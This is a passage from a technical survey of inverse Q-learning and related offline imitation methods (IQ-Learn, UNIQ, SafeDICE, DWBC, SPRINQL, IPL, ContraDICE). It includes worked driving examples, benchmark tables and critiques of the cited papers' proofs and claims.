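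Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the implied reward tracks the quality of generated text. For IQ-Learn, its rank correlation with the standard metrics was up to 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. For the cloned model, the correlation was close to zero on all three tasks, as expected, because cloning leaves V undetermined and the implied reward depends on V. The IQ-Learn correlations aren't evidence about purely offline training, because they came from the version that also trained on some of the model's own samples, which the researchers found necessary for consistent results.

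### Later work on language models

*Beyond Imitation* uses the reduction to cloning in reverse, recovering rewards from a cloned model. Fine-tuning is IQ-Learn with γ = 1 and no penalty, so a fine-tuned model already contains an implicit reward for every token, equal to log π up to shaping. Summing log π over an answer favours short answers, because every term is zero or negative. The method therefore rewards each token with its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. In one example, the researchers changed the multiplier in an overtime calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward while most other tokens kept their rewards.

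They fine-tuned four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers, then trained them further with this reward. The resulting models beat the fine-tuned ones in head-to-head comparisons. The reward contains no information beyond the two saved models, so the gain presumably comes from pushing the model further in the direction it moved during the second half of fine-tuning.

The paper also proves that errors in the recovered reward are bounded by errors in the policy. The proof assumes a strongly convex reward penalty, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without a penalty, so the two results don't apply to the same model.

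Yu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Distillation*, use IQ-Learn to train a small model to imitate a large one. Because the large model is available, the learner has access to its probabilities for every possible token. In a sample of 20 texts from a 3-billion-parameter model, the 7 most likely tokens held at least 90% of the probability on average. The method therefore computes values over only the most likely tokens, which together hold a share p of the probability.

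Yu and colleagues prove that this changes the optimal Q-values by at most −γ log(p)/(1 − γ). For p = 0.9, the bound is about 0.1 with γ = 0.5 but 10.4 with γ = 0.99, enough to change the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of more than 30,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the method looks only a few tokens ahead or keeps almost all of the probability. They report that the method improves performance in practice.

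### Which recordings favour inverse Q-learning

With plentiful recordings of everything the expert does, plain cloning is hard to beat. In the two-state example, cloning recovers the expert's 80% exactly, while IQ-Learn with α = 1 and an entropy weight of 1 gives 71% however much data it has. Foster and colleagues' results suggest that cloning with the log-probability objective often works well on long tasks.

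The evidence for inverse Q-learning is strongest when data are scarce. On the smallest subsets of a summarisation dataset, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that cloning got worse as training continued, while IQ-Learn didn't. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning didn't fix the problem. IQ-Learn's gains were also larger on datasets with longer answers, where next states can provide more information. The models were small by 2026 standards, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to the largest systems.

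Choosing between the methods is also easier for text than for robots. Setting λ = 0 gives cloning, so a developer can train with several values of λ, including 0, generate answers from each model and keep the one that scores best. A robot developer who can't run the policy can only check the log-probability it assigns to held-out actions. This measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in states the expert visited, but not what the policy would do after a mistake.

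## Learning to avoid undesired demonstrations

Inverse Q-learning can also learn from examples of behaviour to avoid, which are often the only labelled recordings. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim et al., 2023) gives the examples of black-box data from crashed cars and toxic chatbot replies reported by users. The rest of the data is usually a much larger, unlabelled mix of good and bad behaviour. The learner has no expert demonstrations and can't act in the environment.

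*No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) adapts inverse Q-learning to this setting. The equations and results below come from a 2024 preprint of the paper, which called the method UNIQ. The preprint describes the method as maximising a statistical distance from the undesired behaviour, while the published abstract describes an objective based on the maximum-entropy principle. Both descriptions fit the objective below.

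### Reversing the objective

UNIQ reverses the reward's role in IQ-Learn's game and replaces the expert's demonstrations with the undesired ones, whose occupancy measure is ρ_B:

min_r min_π  E_B[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r)

Training now lowers the reward for undesired behaviour and raises it for whatever the learner does instead. The policy still maximises reward plus entropy. Hoang and colleagues call the problem cooperative because the reward and the policy both lower the objective, whereas in imitation they move it in opposite directions.

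Solving for the reward first leaves

max_π  ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_B) + H(π)

so the learner moves as far from the undesired behaviour as it can while staying as random as it can. The preprint prints this result with a minus sign in front of the entropy, which would favour predictable behaviour. The slip happens in the proof, where −H(π) becomes +H(π) as the terms move around. It does no damage, because the algorithm follows from the original objective.

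The closed-form policy survives the change of sign. The terms that contain the policy are the same as in imitation, so the best policy is still exp(Q − V). The telescoping sum then gives a problem in Q alone:

min_Q  E_B[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + ψ(r_Q)

where r_Q is the implied reward. Without the penalty, this is E_B[log π_Q(a|s)], the average log-probability of the undesired actions. Behavioural cloning would maximise it, and UNIQ minimises it.

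### An objective without a floor

A log-probability is at most zero but has no lower bound. Suppose a driver behind a lorry chooses once between overtaking and staying back, and nothing follows, so Q equals the reward. The undesired drivers always overtake, so the objective to minimise is log π(overtake). In the table, Q for overtaking stays at 0 while Q for staying back rises. The penalty is the average squared reward, and 80% of the unlabelled drivers overtake.

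| Q for staying back | No penalty | Penalty on undesired data only | Penalty on unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −1.11 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| 100 | −100 | −100 | 1,900 |

A penalty on the undesired data alone changes nothing, because those data never show anyone staying back, so the learner can raise the Q-value of staying back without increasing the penalty. If the penalty also covers the unlabelled data, the loss has a minimum, because the squared term eventually outgrows the log-probability. At that minimum, Q is −0.59 for overtaking and 2.38 for staying back, and the learner overtakes 5% of the time.

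The floor exists only for actions that the unlabelled data contain. If no recording shows a car on the hard shoulder, the learner can raise Q for driving there without penalty, which makes overtaking less likely and lowers the objective without limit. IQ-Learn doesn't have this problem, because its gradient pushes Q down for every action, recorded or not. Avoidance reverses the gradient, which pushes Q up for unrecorded actions. Hoang and colleagues therefore compute V only over actions from the unlabelled data.

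They also tried the objective without unlabelled data, alongside a simple baseline that minimises the log-probability of the undesired actions. Both gave inconsistent results and failed to learn a correct policy, as expected from the example.

The preprint's penalty would not work either. The preprint gives ψ(t) = t − t² and cites IQ-Learn, but IQ-Learn maximises this function, which it calls φ. When minimised, t − t² favours extreme rewards in either direction. A floor needs the opposite sign, such as t² − t. The experiments presumably used something like this, because otherwise the Q-values would have diverged.

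### Why the problem is no longer convex

Without a penalty, avoidance minimises the same concave function of Q that IQ-Learn maximises, and a concave function can have several local minima. The squared penalty is convex, so the shape of the combined objective depends on which of the two terms is stronger.

Suppose the undesired driver overtakes half the time and stays back otherwise, and half the unlabelled drivers overtake. With a penalty weight of ¼, the objective has two equally good minima, one where the learner overtakes 98% of the time and one where it overtakes 2% of the time. The starting values of Q determine which one the learner reaches. With a penalty weight of ½ or more, the only minimum is to overtake half the time. The learner then copies the driver it was supposed to avoid, because the entropy bonus is also largest for that behaviour.

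So when the reward and policy cooperate, training is no longer adversarial, but it can still reach a bad solution. Demonstrations of desired behavior would help. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* that, with KL divergences, the problem is convex again if the weight on matching desired data is at least as large as the weight on avoiding undesired data.

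### Density ratios from two classifiers

The labelled set is small, so averaging the implied reward over it directly would be noisy. UNIQ averages over the unlabelled data instead and corrects for the difference:

E_B[r_Q] = E_M[τ r_Q], where τ(s,a) = ρ_B(s,a)/ρ_M(s,a)

Here ρ_M is the occupancy measure of the unlabelled data, and τ is a density ratio. If 80% of the unlabelled drivers overtake and the drivers in the undesired demonstrations always do, τ is 1.25 for overtaking and 0 for staying back.

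To estimate τ, Hoang and colleagues train two classifiers. The first, μ₁, learns to output 1 on undesired steps and 0 on unlabelled ones, and the second, μ₂, learns the reverse. Their best outputs are

μ₁ = ρ_B/(ρ_B + ρ_M) and μ₂ = ρ_M/(ρ_B + ρ_M)

and μ₁/μ₂ is the ratio. For overtaking, the outputs are 0.56 and 0.44, which gives 1.25 again. Since the best μ₂ is just 1 − μ₁, one classifier would be enough in theory, and its odds would give the ratio as they do in GAIL. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) uses a single classifier in this way to estimate how much more often an expert visits a step than a mixed dataset does.

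With the ratios fixed, UNIQ trains the Q-network to minimise

E_M[τ r_Q + ψ(r_Q)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The correction requires the unlabelled data to contain every kind of undesired step. It also adds no information about what is undesired, which still comes from the small labelled set through the classifiers.

Another difficulty is that the labels apply to whole recordings. Most of a recording that ends in a crash is ordinary driving, and the ratio for those steps is well above zero, so the learner has some incentive to avoid ordinary driving too. Hoang and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave extracting the good parts of bad recordings to future work.

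### Weighted cloning

UNIQ doesn't use exp(Q − V) directly as its policy. It clones the unlabelled data and weights each step by that quantity:

max_π  E_M[ exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) log π(a|s) ]

The resulting policy can't favour actions that are missing from the data, whose Q-values are least reliable. In tests on four tasks, deriving the policy directly from Q made the learning curves fluctuate much more.

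According to the preprint, weighted cloning recovers the soft-optimal policy exactly. That is true if every action in a state counts once. But with V summed over all actions, as in the theory, cloning samples from the unlabelled data gives each action a probability proportional to its soft-optimal probability times its frequency in those data. In the lorry example, the soft-optimal policy overtakes 5% of the time. If 80% of the unlabelled drivers overtake, the cloned policy does so 17% of the time.

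### SafeDICE: subtracting the undesired data

Jang and colleagues considered maximising the KL divergence from the undesired data and rejected it, because KL has no upper limit and the objective can blow up. SafeDICE turns avoidance back into imitation. It assumes that the unlabelled data are a mixture of desired and undesired behaviour with an undesired share of α. The desired behaviour is then what remains after a subtraction:

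ρ_desired = (ρ_M − α ρ_B)/(1 − α)

The learner minimises the KL divergence from its occupancy measure to this estimate. As in ordinary imitation, the problem is convex and bounded below. A classifier again estimates the density ratio. A single convex minimisation over a value function then turns this ratio into a weight for each unlabelled step, and weighted behavioural cloning on those steps gives the policy.

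The true value of α is unknown. An estimate that is too small leaves undesired behaviour in the target, and one that is too large makes some frequencies negative after the subtraction. Jang and colleagues use the smallest value of ρ_M/ρ_B over all state-action pairs, which is the largest α that keeps every frequency at zero or above. This estimate equals the true α if the undesired drivers do something that the desired drivers never do.

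Suppose desired drivers overtake 10% of the time, undesired drivers always overtake, and the unlabelled data contain equal amounts of each. Then 55% of the unlabelled drivers overtake. With the correct α of 0.5, the subtraction gives the right rate for desired drivers, (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 10%. The rule instead sets α to 0.55, so the estimated desired driver never overtakes. This estimate is too cautious, but the error is small if desired drivers rarely do what undesired drivers do.

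Jang and colleagues claim that this error, measured as the total variation distance between the true and estimated desired behaviour, is at most ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the smallest value of ρ_desired/ρ_B. Their proof has a sign error in the expansion of 1 − α, and the correct bound is ε, which is only slightly weaker. In the example, ε is 0.1, so the claimed bound is 0.091, but the actual distance is 0.1.

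A bigger practical concern is that SafeDICE takes the minimum over a neural network's outputs, so one overconfident output can set α. If the classifier gives a single unlabelled step a 90% probability of being undesired, α can be at most 0.11. In the example, the target would then overtake 49% of the time, not much less than the 55% in the unlabelled data.

### DWBC: a classifier that weights cloning

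Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) began as a method for copying experts with the help of mixed data, but both Jang's and Hoang's teams reversed it to use as a baseline. The reversed version trains a classifier d to recognise undesired steps by minimising

−η E_B[log d] − E_M[log(1 − d)] + η E_B[log(1 − d)]

where η is the assumed share of undesired behaviour in the unlabelled data. The last term corrects for undesired steps that the second term wrongly treats as acceptable. The best classifier is d = ηρ_B/ρ_M, which is the probability that an unlabelled step came from an undesired driver. In the original method, the classifier also receives the log-probability that the current policy gives to the action, as *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) describes, so the two networks learn together.

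Hoang and colleagues cloned the unlabelled data with weights of 1/d − 1, which exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Suppose undesired drivers overtake 90% of the time, desired drivers 10%, and η is correctly set to one half. Then d is 0.9 for overtaking and 0.1 for staying back, the weights are 0.11 and 9, and the cloned policy overtakes 1% of the time. Weights of 1 − d would have given the desired drivers' 10%.

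DWBC doesn't need a Q-function, and its weights don't account for what happens after an action. It requires choosing η, and if η is too large, the third term outweighs the second on some steps and the loss is unbounded below. Jang and colleagues found DWBC sensitive to its settings, which is a serious drawback when the only way to compare settings is to run the policies in a risky environment.

### Safety and performance on Safety-Gym

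Safety-Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks in which the agent earns a return for completing the task and incurs a cost for entering hazards or touching obstacles. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a series of positions, and in the harder Button task, it must press a series of buttons. The Point robot is easier to control than the Car. Hoang and colleagues trained one policy to maximise return without regard for cost and another to keep the cost below a threshold. They built the unlabelled set from 1,600 recordings of the first policy and 1,600, 400 or 100 of the second. The labelled set contained recordings of the first policy in which the cost exceeded the threshold.

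With 1,600 safe recordings, UNIQ had the lowest cost on every task. Each cell gives cost / return. The last column gives results for a policy that learned from the safe recordings alone. The cost threshold is 25, except on Car-Button, where it is 50.

| Task | Cloning everything | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Safe recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 42.7 / 26.8 | 33.0 / 26.5 | 36.3 / 26.6 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 26.0 / 25.9 |
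| Car-Goal | 43.4 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 28.1 | 36.4 / 29.8 | 15.4 / 21.0 | 23.6 / 26.2 |
| Point-Button | 92.9 / 25.9 | 61.5 / 22.0 | 66.5 / 23.0 | 12.2 / 8.8 | 29.1 / 16.4 |
| Car-Button | 132.3 / 14.1 | 101.0 / 10.1 | 116.2 / 11.8 | 35.9 / 2.3 | 56.7 / 4.4 |

Of the four methods, only UNIQ met the threshold, and it did so on all four tasks, but it also had the lowest returns. On Point-Goal, its return was about a fifth lower than SafeDICE's and its cost was a third lower. On Point-Button, the cost fell by more than 80%, and the return fell from 23.0 to 8.8.

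Hoang and colleagues attribute the low Button returns to a lack of high-return options once undesired actions are avoided. This is partly right, since safe behaviour earns less on these tasks. But the policy that learned from safe recordings alone got nearly twice UNIQ's return on both Button tasks, so UNIQ also avoids some things that safe agents do. This follows from its objective, which discourages behaving like the undesired agent but doesn't reward pressing buttons, even though the undesired agent presses them too. A robot that stood still in a safe place would have the lowest cost, so the cost results mean little without the returns.

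The averages also don't show how bad the worst runs were. On Point-Goal, the mean cost of the worst 10% of runs was 101.0 for UNIQ, with wide variation, 94.8 for SafeDICE and 90.1 for DWBC. On Point-Button, UNIQ did much better than SafeDICE on this measure, at 61.5 against 187.3.

The results look better on two MuJoCo tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. With 400 safe and 1,600 undesired recordings in the unlabelled set and five labelled ones, UNIQ's cost on Cheetah was 0, against 554 for SafeDICE, and its return was 2,661 against 2,861. On Ant it had a lower cost (13 against 464) and a slightly higher return. The results were almost the same with one labelled recording. Speeding is probably an easy case for a classifier, because an agent that runs too fast does so for most of the recording, whereas a robot that clips an obstacle behaves normally for the rest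 of its run.

SafeDICE did better in its own paper, where it beat cloning, DWBC and two other methods on nearly every safety measure across five tasks. The table above reverses the ranking of DWBC and SafeDICE, but the two teams used different datasets, and DWBC's results depend on its tuning. Hoang and colleagues also ran UNIQ on SafeDICE's own Point-Goal and Point-Button data, and report that UNIQ had a lower cost than SafeDICE there too.

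### Does the unlabelled data matter?

The preprint says that the density ratio makes the training outcome independent of the quality of the unlabelled data, and presents this as an advantage over SafeDICE. The table shows how the cost changed as the safe recordings became scarcer.

| Task | Method | 1,600 safe | 400 safe | 100 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | UNIQ | 23.5 | 27.1 | 40.6 |
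| | SafeDICE | 36.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Car-Goal | UNIQ | 15.4 | 31.0 | 53.1 |
| | SafeDICE | 36.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| Point-Button | UNIQ | 12.2 | 19.1 | 55.5 |
| | SafeDICE | 66.5 | 114.6 | 128.6 |
| Car-Button | UNIQ | 35.9 | 65.8 | 144.0 |
| | SafeDICE | 116.2 | 198.1 | 232.5 |

UNIQ's cost rose on every task, by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5. With 400 safe recordings it met the threshold only on Point-Button, and with 100 it didn't meet the threshold on any task. On Car-Goal with 100 safe recordings, it was barely safer than cloning everything, which had a cost of 56.2. UNIQ still had a lower cost than SafeDICE throughout, but its results clearly depend on the unlabelled data.

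The claim of independence from the unlabelled data holds for only one term of the objective. With exact ratios, E_M[τ r_Q] equals E_B[r_Q] whatever the unlabelled data are. But the penalty and the cloning step both average over the unlabelled data without correction. In the lorry example, the soft-optimal policy overtakes 16% of the time if half the unlabelled drivers overtake, and 5% if 80% do.

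That effect can't explain the rising costs, because here more bad data make the learner more careful. Cloning has the opposite effect, but with exact ratios the effect is too small. Even if 94% of the unlabelled drivers overtook, which matches the share of undesired recordings at the hardest level, the cloned policy would overtake only 0.2% of the time. The rise in the experiments more likely comes from estimation error. The classifiers see few safe steps, so they can easily misjudge them, and weighted cloning has only 100 safe recordings to learn from.

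Later methods for the same setting have the same problem. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE broke the cost constraint on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to undesired demonstrations that covered too little of the unsafe behaviour. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains a cost for each step to be higher on a group of undesired recordings than on a group of unlabelled ones. It then clones the unlabelled data, giving more weight to recordings with a low total cost.

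The comparison is informative only if the unlabelled group contains at least one safe recording. For a group of K recordings and a safe share of q, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − q)^K. If half the unlabelled recordings are safe, a group of ten almost always contains one. If 100 of 1,700 are safe, the probability is 45% for a group of ten and 95% for a group of 50.

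## Learning from desired and undesired demonstrations together

UNIQ and SafeDICE learn what to avoid, but their labelled data include no examples of a task done well. That is probably why UNIQ's robots kept their costs low but pressed few buttons. Even one desired demonstration would help, and people can often give other kinds of label too. An instructor can rank drivers by skill, and a passenger can say which of two rides was better.

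### Ranked levels of skill

The method in *SPRINQL* takes demonstrations sorted into levels, from experts at level 1 down to the weakest drivers at level N. It puts a weighted mixture of the levels where IQ-Learn has the expert's average reward:

Σ_i w_i E_i[r], where w₁ > w₂ > … and the weights sum to 1

Suppose experts tailgate 2% of the time, average drivers 20% and poor drivers 60%. If their demonstrations are mixed with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a learner that matches the mixture tailgates 13% of the time, much more often than the experts. But the demonstrations from average and poor drivers cover many more states, and expert data alone are too scarce to estimate the expert's average reward well.

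To pull the learner back towards the expert, SPRINQL changes the reward penalty. IQ-Learn penalises r², while SPRINQL penalises (r − r̄)², where r̄ is a reference reward that gives higher values to higher levels. SPRINQL learns r̄ before it trains the Q-function. For two recordings from different levels, with totals R₁ and R₂ under r̄, the model says that recording 1 is the better one with probability

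exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Training raises the probability of the known ranking and also pulls the rewards within each level together.

The weights also come from r̄. Each w_i is the average of r̄ at level i, divided by the sum of these averages. If all recordings have the same length, adding a constant to r̄ changes the weights but not the training loss. For example, averages of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while averages of 12, 11 and 10 give 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. The loss therefore can't be strictly convex for recordings of equal length, although *SPRINQL* states that it is. Something else, such as the output range of the network, must determine the weights.

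With the new penalty, exp(Q − V) no longer minimises the objective at a fixed Q, so SPRINQL maximises a lower bound instead. Written with the discount factor, the penalty expands to

(Q − r̄)² + γ²V(s')² + 2γ(r̄ − Q)V(s')

and SPRINQL replaces r̄ − Q with zero wherever it is negative. For non-negative Q-values, a higher V then always lowers the objective, which makes exp(Q − V) the best policy again. But the bound can be very loose. Suppose r̄ is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, and ignore entropy. The Q-function that implies exactly this reward is 100 everywhere, and its true penalty is zero. The lower bound charges it 99² + 99² = 19,602, because Q is far above r̄. Long-run values are normally much larger than single rewards, so the bound is loose in most long tasks.

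It may also be unnecessary. For a fixed reward, the penalty (r − r̄)² doesn't depend on the policy, so exp(Q − V) is still the best policy for the reward that Q implies. The argument that justified IQ-Learn's χ² penalty therefore applies here too. With tabular Q-values, any point with zero gradient is a global maximum of the original objective.

The experiments used demonstrations from three levels of expertise. On the MuJoCo tasks, the learner had 1,000 steps from the expert, 10,000 from the middle level and 25,000 from the lowest. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it had 100, 5,000 and 10,000. SPRINQL averaged 67.7 across six tasks, on a scale where 100 matches the expert. Weighted cloning came next with 15.4, and DWBC scored 14.6. IQ-Learn scored 6.7 when trained on the expert data alone and −8.6 when trained on all the data. Removing either the mixture matching or the reference reward lowered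 SPRINQL's performance.

The team made the lower-level demonstrations by adding noise to expert actions, whereas real poor drivers have bad habits, which may be harder to learn from. The paper also lists as a limitation that the method needs a lot of suboptimal data with clearly identified levels. Because its weights are never negative, SPRINQL copies the lowest level a little rather than avoiding it.

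### Preferred and rejected clips

People often find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to demonstrate a task. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, fit a Q-function directly to such comparisons. Their method, IPL, adds up the implicit rewards over each clip:

R(clip) = Σ_t [ Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) ]

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the total rewards of two clips into the probability that a person prefers the first, and training raises the probability of the choices people made. The usual approach fits a reward network with the same loss and then runs reinforcement learning with the learned reward. IPL needs only the Q-function and the standard policy and value networks, with no separate reward network.

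Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the level of the reward. Adding 1 to every reward leaves all the preferences unchanged, but with γ = 0.99 it raises every Q-value by 100. An algorithm that keeps improving its policy could therefore raise the Q-values without limit. To prevent this, IPL penalises the squared implicit reward, as IQ-Learn does, and the penalty proved essential. The table gives normalised scores on four tasks where people supplied the comparisons.

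| Task | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Robot arm, lifting | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Robot arm, moving a can | 57.6 | 13.8 |

On all eight tasks, IPL averaged 79.2, while Hejna and Sadigh's own version of the usual approach, with a reward network and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 83.7. IPL's results varied less between runs, and it used 20% fewer parameters. When Hejna and Sadigh shrank both methods to about 14,000 parameters, IPL did better. They report that training was sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward, because in IPL the reward and the policy change at the same time.

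Comparisons can also distinguish between rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well. In the two-state example, the button reward and the state-only reward both explain why the expert presses A 80% of the time. Suppose a person compares two one-step clips, one of the agent pressing A in s1 and one of it sitting in s2. Under the button reward, the steps are worth 1.386 and 0, so the person prefers the first clip 80% of the time. Under the state-only reward, they are worth 0 and 1.763, so the person prefers the first clip only 15% of the time. If every pair of steps appears in some comparison, the reward is determined up to a constant. This assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Someone who knows that pressing A leads to s2 may well credit the first clip for that.

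Single-step problems have no next state, so the implicit reward is just Q. If the policy must stay close to a reference model π_ref, the difference between two Q-values is proportional to the difference in log(π/π_ref). The comparison loss then needs only the policy. Hejna and Sadigh point out that this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use to fine-tune language models on pairs of answers.

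### Towards one dataset and away from another

Ranks and comparisons are relative, whereas a recording of a crash comes with an absolute label. ContraDICE, the method Hoang and colleagues propose in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, uses one set of desired and one set of undesired demonstrations, plus unlabelled data. It minimises

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) − α KL(ρ_π‖ρ_B)

where α sets how strongly the learner avoids the undesired behaviour. Subtracting a convex function usually destroys convexity. Here it doesn't, as writing out both divergences shows:

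Σ ρ_π [ (1 − α) log ρ_π − log ρ_E + α log ρ_B ]

The last two terms are linear in ρ_π. The function x log x is convex, so the first term is convex as long as 1 − α is not negative. The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a convex set, so the problem is convex for α up to 1. At α = 1, the objective is linear, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(ρ_E/ρ_B). Above 1, the objective is concave.

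The proof works because both divergences contain the same term, ρ_π log ρ_π. With χ², the curvature for each action is proportional to 1/ρ_E − α/ρ_B. If α = 0.5 and an action makes up 60% of the desired data and 10% of the undesired data, this is 1.67 − 5, which is negative. So the χ² version can lose its convexity at the actions that distinguish good drivers from bad ones.

For a single decision, the solution has a formula. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a common multiplier gives

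π(a) ∝ ( ρ_E(a) / ρ_B(a)^α )^(1/(1−α))

Suppose careful drivers behind a lorry stay back 60% of the time, overtake 30% and tailgate 10%, while the undesired drivers do these things 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. With α = 0.5, the formula is ρ_E²/ρ_B, which gives 3.6 for staying back, 0.15 for overtaking and 0.033 for tailgating before rescaling.

| α | Stay back | Overtake | Tailgate |
|---|---|---|---|
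| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The learner almost never overtakes, though careful drivers do it 30% of the time. Avoiding undesired data exaggerates whatever sets the expert apart, rather than making the learner a better copy of the expert. This can produce strange behaviour. Suppose careful drivers stay back 90% of the time and turn off the road 10%, while undesired drivers stay back 50%, tailgate 49% and turn off 1%. The learner turns off 38% of the time with α = 0.5 and 99% of the time with α = 0.8, because undesired drivers rarely turn off.

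When both groups show a behaviour equally often, so that ρ_E equals ρ_B, the formula reduces to ρ_E whatever α is. UNIQ somewhat discourages even the ordinary driving in a recording that ends in a crash. Because ContraDICE also learns from desired data, it leaves ordinary driving at its normal weight, at least before rescaling.

### Back to IQ-Learn's objective

For tasks with many steps, ContraDICE first rewrites its objective around ρ_U, the occupancy measure of the desired and unlabelled data combined:

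(1 − α) KL(ρ_π‖ρ_U) − E_π[Ψ], where Ψ = log(ρ_E/ρ_U) − α log(ρ_B/ρ_U)

This is offline reinforcement learning with the reward Ψ and a penalty for leaving the recorded data. The occupancy measure has to obey flow constraints, which say that the agent enters each state as often as the dynamics and its earlier actions allow. Attaching a multiplier Q(s,a) to each constraint turns the constraint terms into (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)] − E_π[r_Q], by the same telescoping sum as in IQ-Learn, with r_Q as the implied reward. For a given Q, one can then solve for the best ρ at each state-action pair separately. Up to a constant in the exponent, this leaves

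max_π min_Q  (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)] + (1 − α) E_U[ exp((Ψ − r_Q)/(1 − α)) ]

The exponential makes training unstable. Hoang and colleagues therefore split off the factor δ = exp(Ψ/(1 − α)) and replace the rest with a straight line, using the inequality eˣ ≥ 1 + x:

min_Q  (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − E_U[ δ r_Q ]

plus a constant. Now substitute the definition of Ψ into δ. All the powers of ρ_U cancel, and ρ_U δ equals

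ρ_T = ( ρ_E / ρ_B^α )^(1/(1−α))

This is the single-decision answer from before, without the rescaling. With the sign flipped, the learner maximises Σ ρ_T r_Q − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)], which is IQ-Learn's objective without a reward penalty and with ρ_T in place of ρ_E. When α = 0, ρ_T equals ρ_E, so the objective is IQ-Learn's own. Hoang and colleagues state this special case only for unlabelled data that coincide with the desired data, but the cancellation makes that condition unnecessary.

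One difference matters, however. IQ-Learn's expert frequencies sum to 1, and those of ρ_T sum to something else, 3.78 in the lorry example. The sum can be written as

Σ ρ_B (ρ_E/ρ_B)^(1/(1−α))

Since the exponent is above 1, the function inside is convex, and Jensen's inequality gives a total of at least 1, with equality only if the two datasets are identical. Adding a constant c to every Q-value changes the objective by (1 − γ)c(Σρ_T − 1), so the learner can always gain by raising all the Q-values together. The original exponential objective doesn't have this problem, but the straight line that replaces the exponential matches it only where the implied reward is zero, and away from that point the objective is no longer bounded. ContraDICE therefore needs a penalty on the reward to have a solution, and it uses r_Q²/2, averaged over ρ_U.

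Hoang and colleagues also tested the exponential version, limiting the exponent to between −7 and 7. This prevented numerical failures, but the scores were lower, and the method failed to learn on some tasks.

### What the algorithm computes

ContraDICE trains two classifiers to estimate ρ_E/ρ_U and ρ_B/ρ_U, and computes δ from these ratios. In the detailed pseudocode, the classifiers take only the next state as input, so they score an action by the state it leads to. Training then alternates between updating a Q-network with V fixed and updating a V-network with Q fixed. The V-update uses extreme Q-learning to approximate the soft value.

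With V fixed, the start-state term doesn't depend on Q. The Q-update minimises −δ r_Q + r_Q²/2 at each recorded step. The solution is r_Q = δ, so the update fits Q(s,a) to δ(s,a) + γV(s'). This is ordinary offline reinforcement learning with a fixed reward δ that the classifiers supply before the Q-function is trained, so the implicit reward in ContraDICE adds nothing to what they provide.

It also means that the policy can end up far from the KL solution. If half the recorded data in the lorry example are desired and half are undesired, the rewards are 10.3 for staying back, 0.33 for overtaking and 0.17 for tailgating. ContraDICE clones the recorded data with weights of exp(Q/β), where β is the weight of a bonus for staying close to recorded behaviour. With β = 1, the learner stays back over 99.9% of the time. With β = 3, it does so 94% of the time, close to the 95% in the KL solution, and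 with β = 15 only 51%. Q-values are larger in long tasks, so the same values of β would give different results there, but the policy would still depend on β.

The rewards are never negative, so a step that only undesired drivers take gets a reward near zero rather than a penalty. As with GAIL, such rewards can favour long episodes, which suits Hopper and Walker better than tasks where the agent should finish quickly.

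### The test on 18 datasets

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on four locomotion tasks, four simulated robot hand tasks and one simulated kitchen task, with two datasets for each. The learner always had one expert trajectory, plus ten undesired trajectories on the locomotion tasks and 25 on the others. The undesired trajectories came from a random policy, a mediocre policy or, on the hand and kitchen tasks, other non-expert data. The unlabelled data contained all of that weaker dataset plus some expert trajectories, 30 for locomotion, 100 for the hand and one for the kitchen. Of the methods in the table below, SMODICE and ILID use classifiers to pick out expert-like steps in the unlabelled data, and ReCOIL does not use classifiers.

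| Method | Labelled data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| Cloning the expert trajectory | Desired | 2.9 |
| SMODICE | Desired | 21.2 |
| ILID | Desired | 32.4 |
| ReCOIL | Desired | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | Desired | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Undesired | 19.5 |
| DWBC, adapted | Both | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Both | 94.1 |

The comparison between 94.1 and 78.8 is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the undesired data. That data improves the score on every dataset, but five of the 18 datasets account for about two thirds of the total gain, and the median gain is 9 points. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five undesired trajectories help about as much as one expert trajectory, since ContraDICE also reaches its best performance with three to five expert trajectories and no undesired data.

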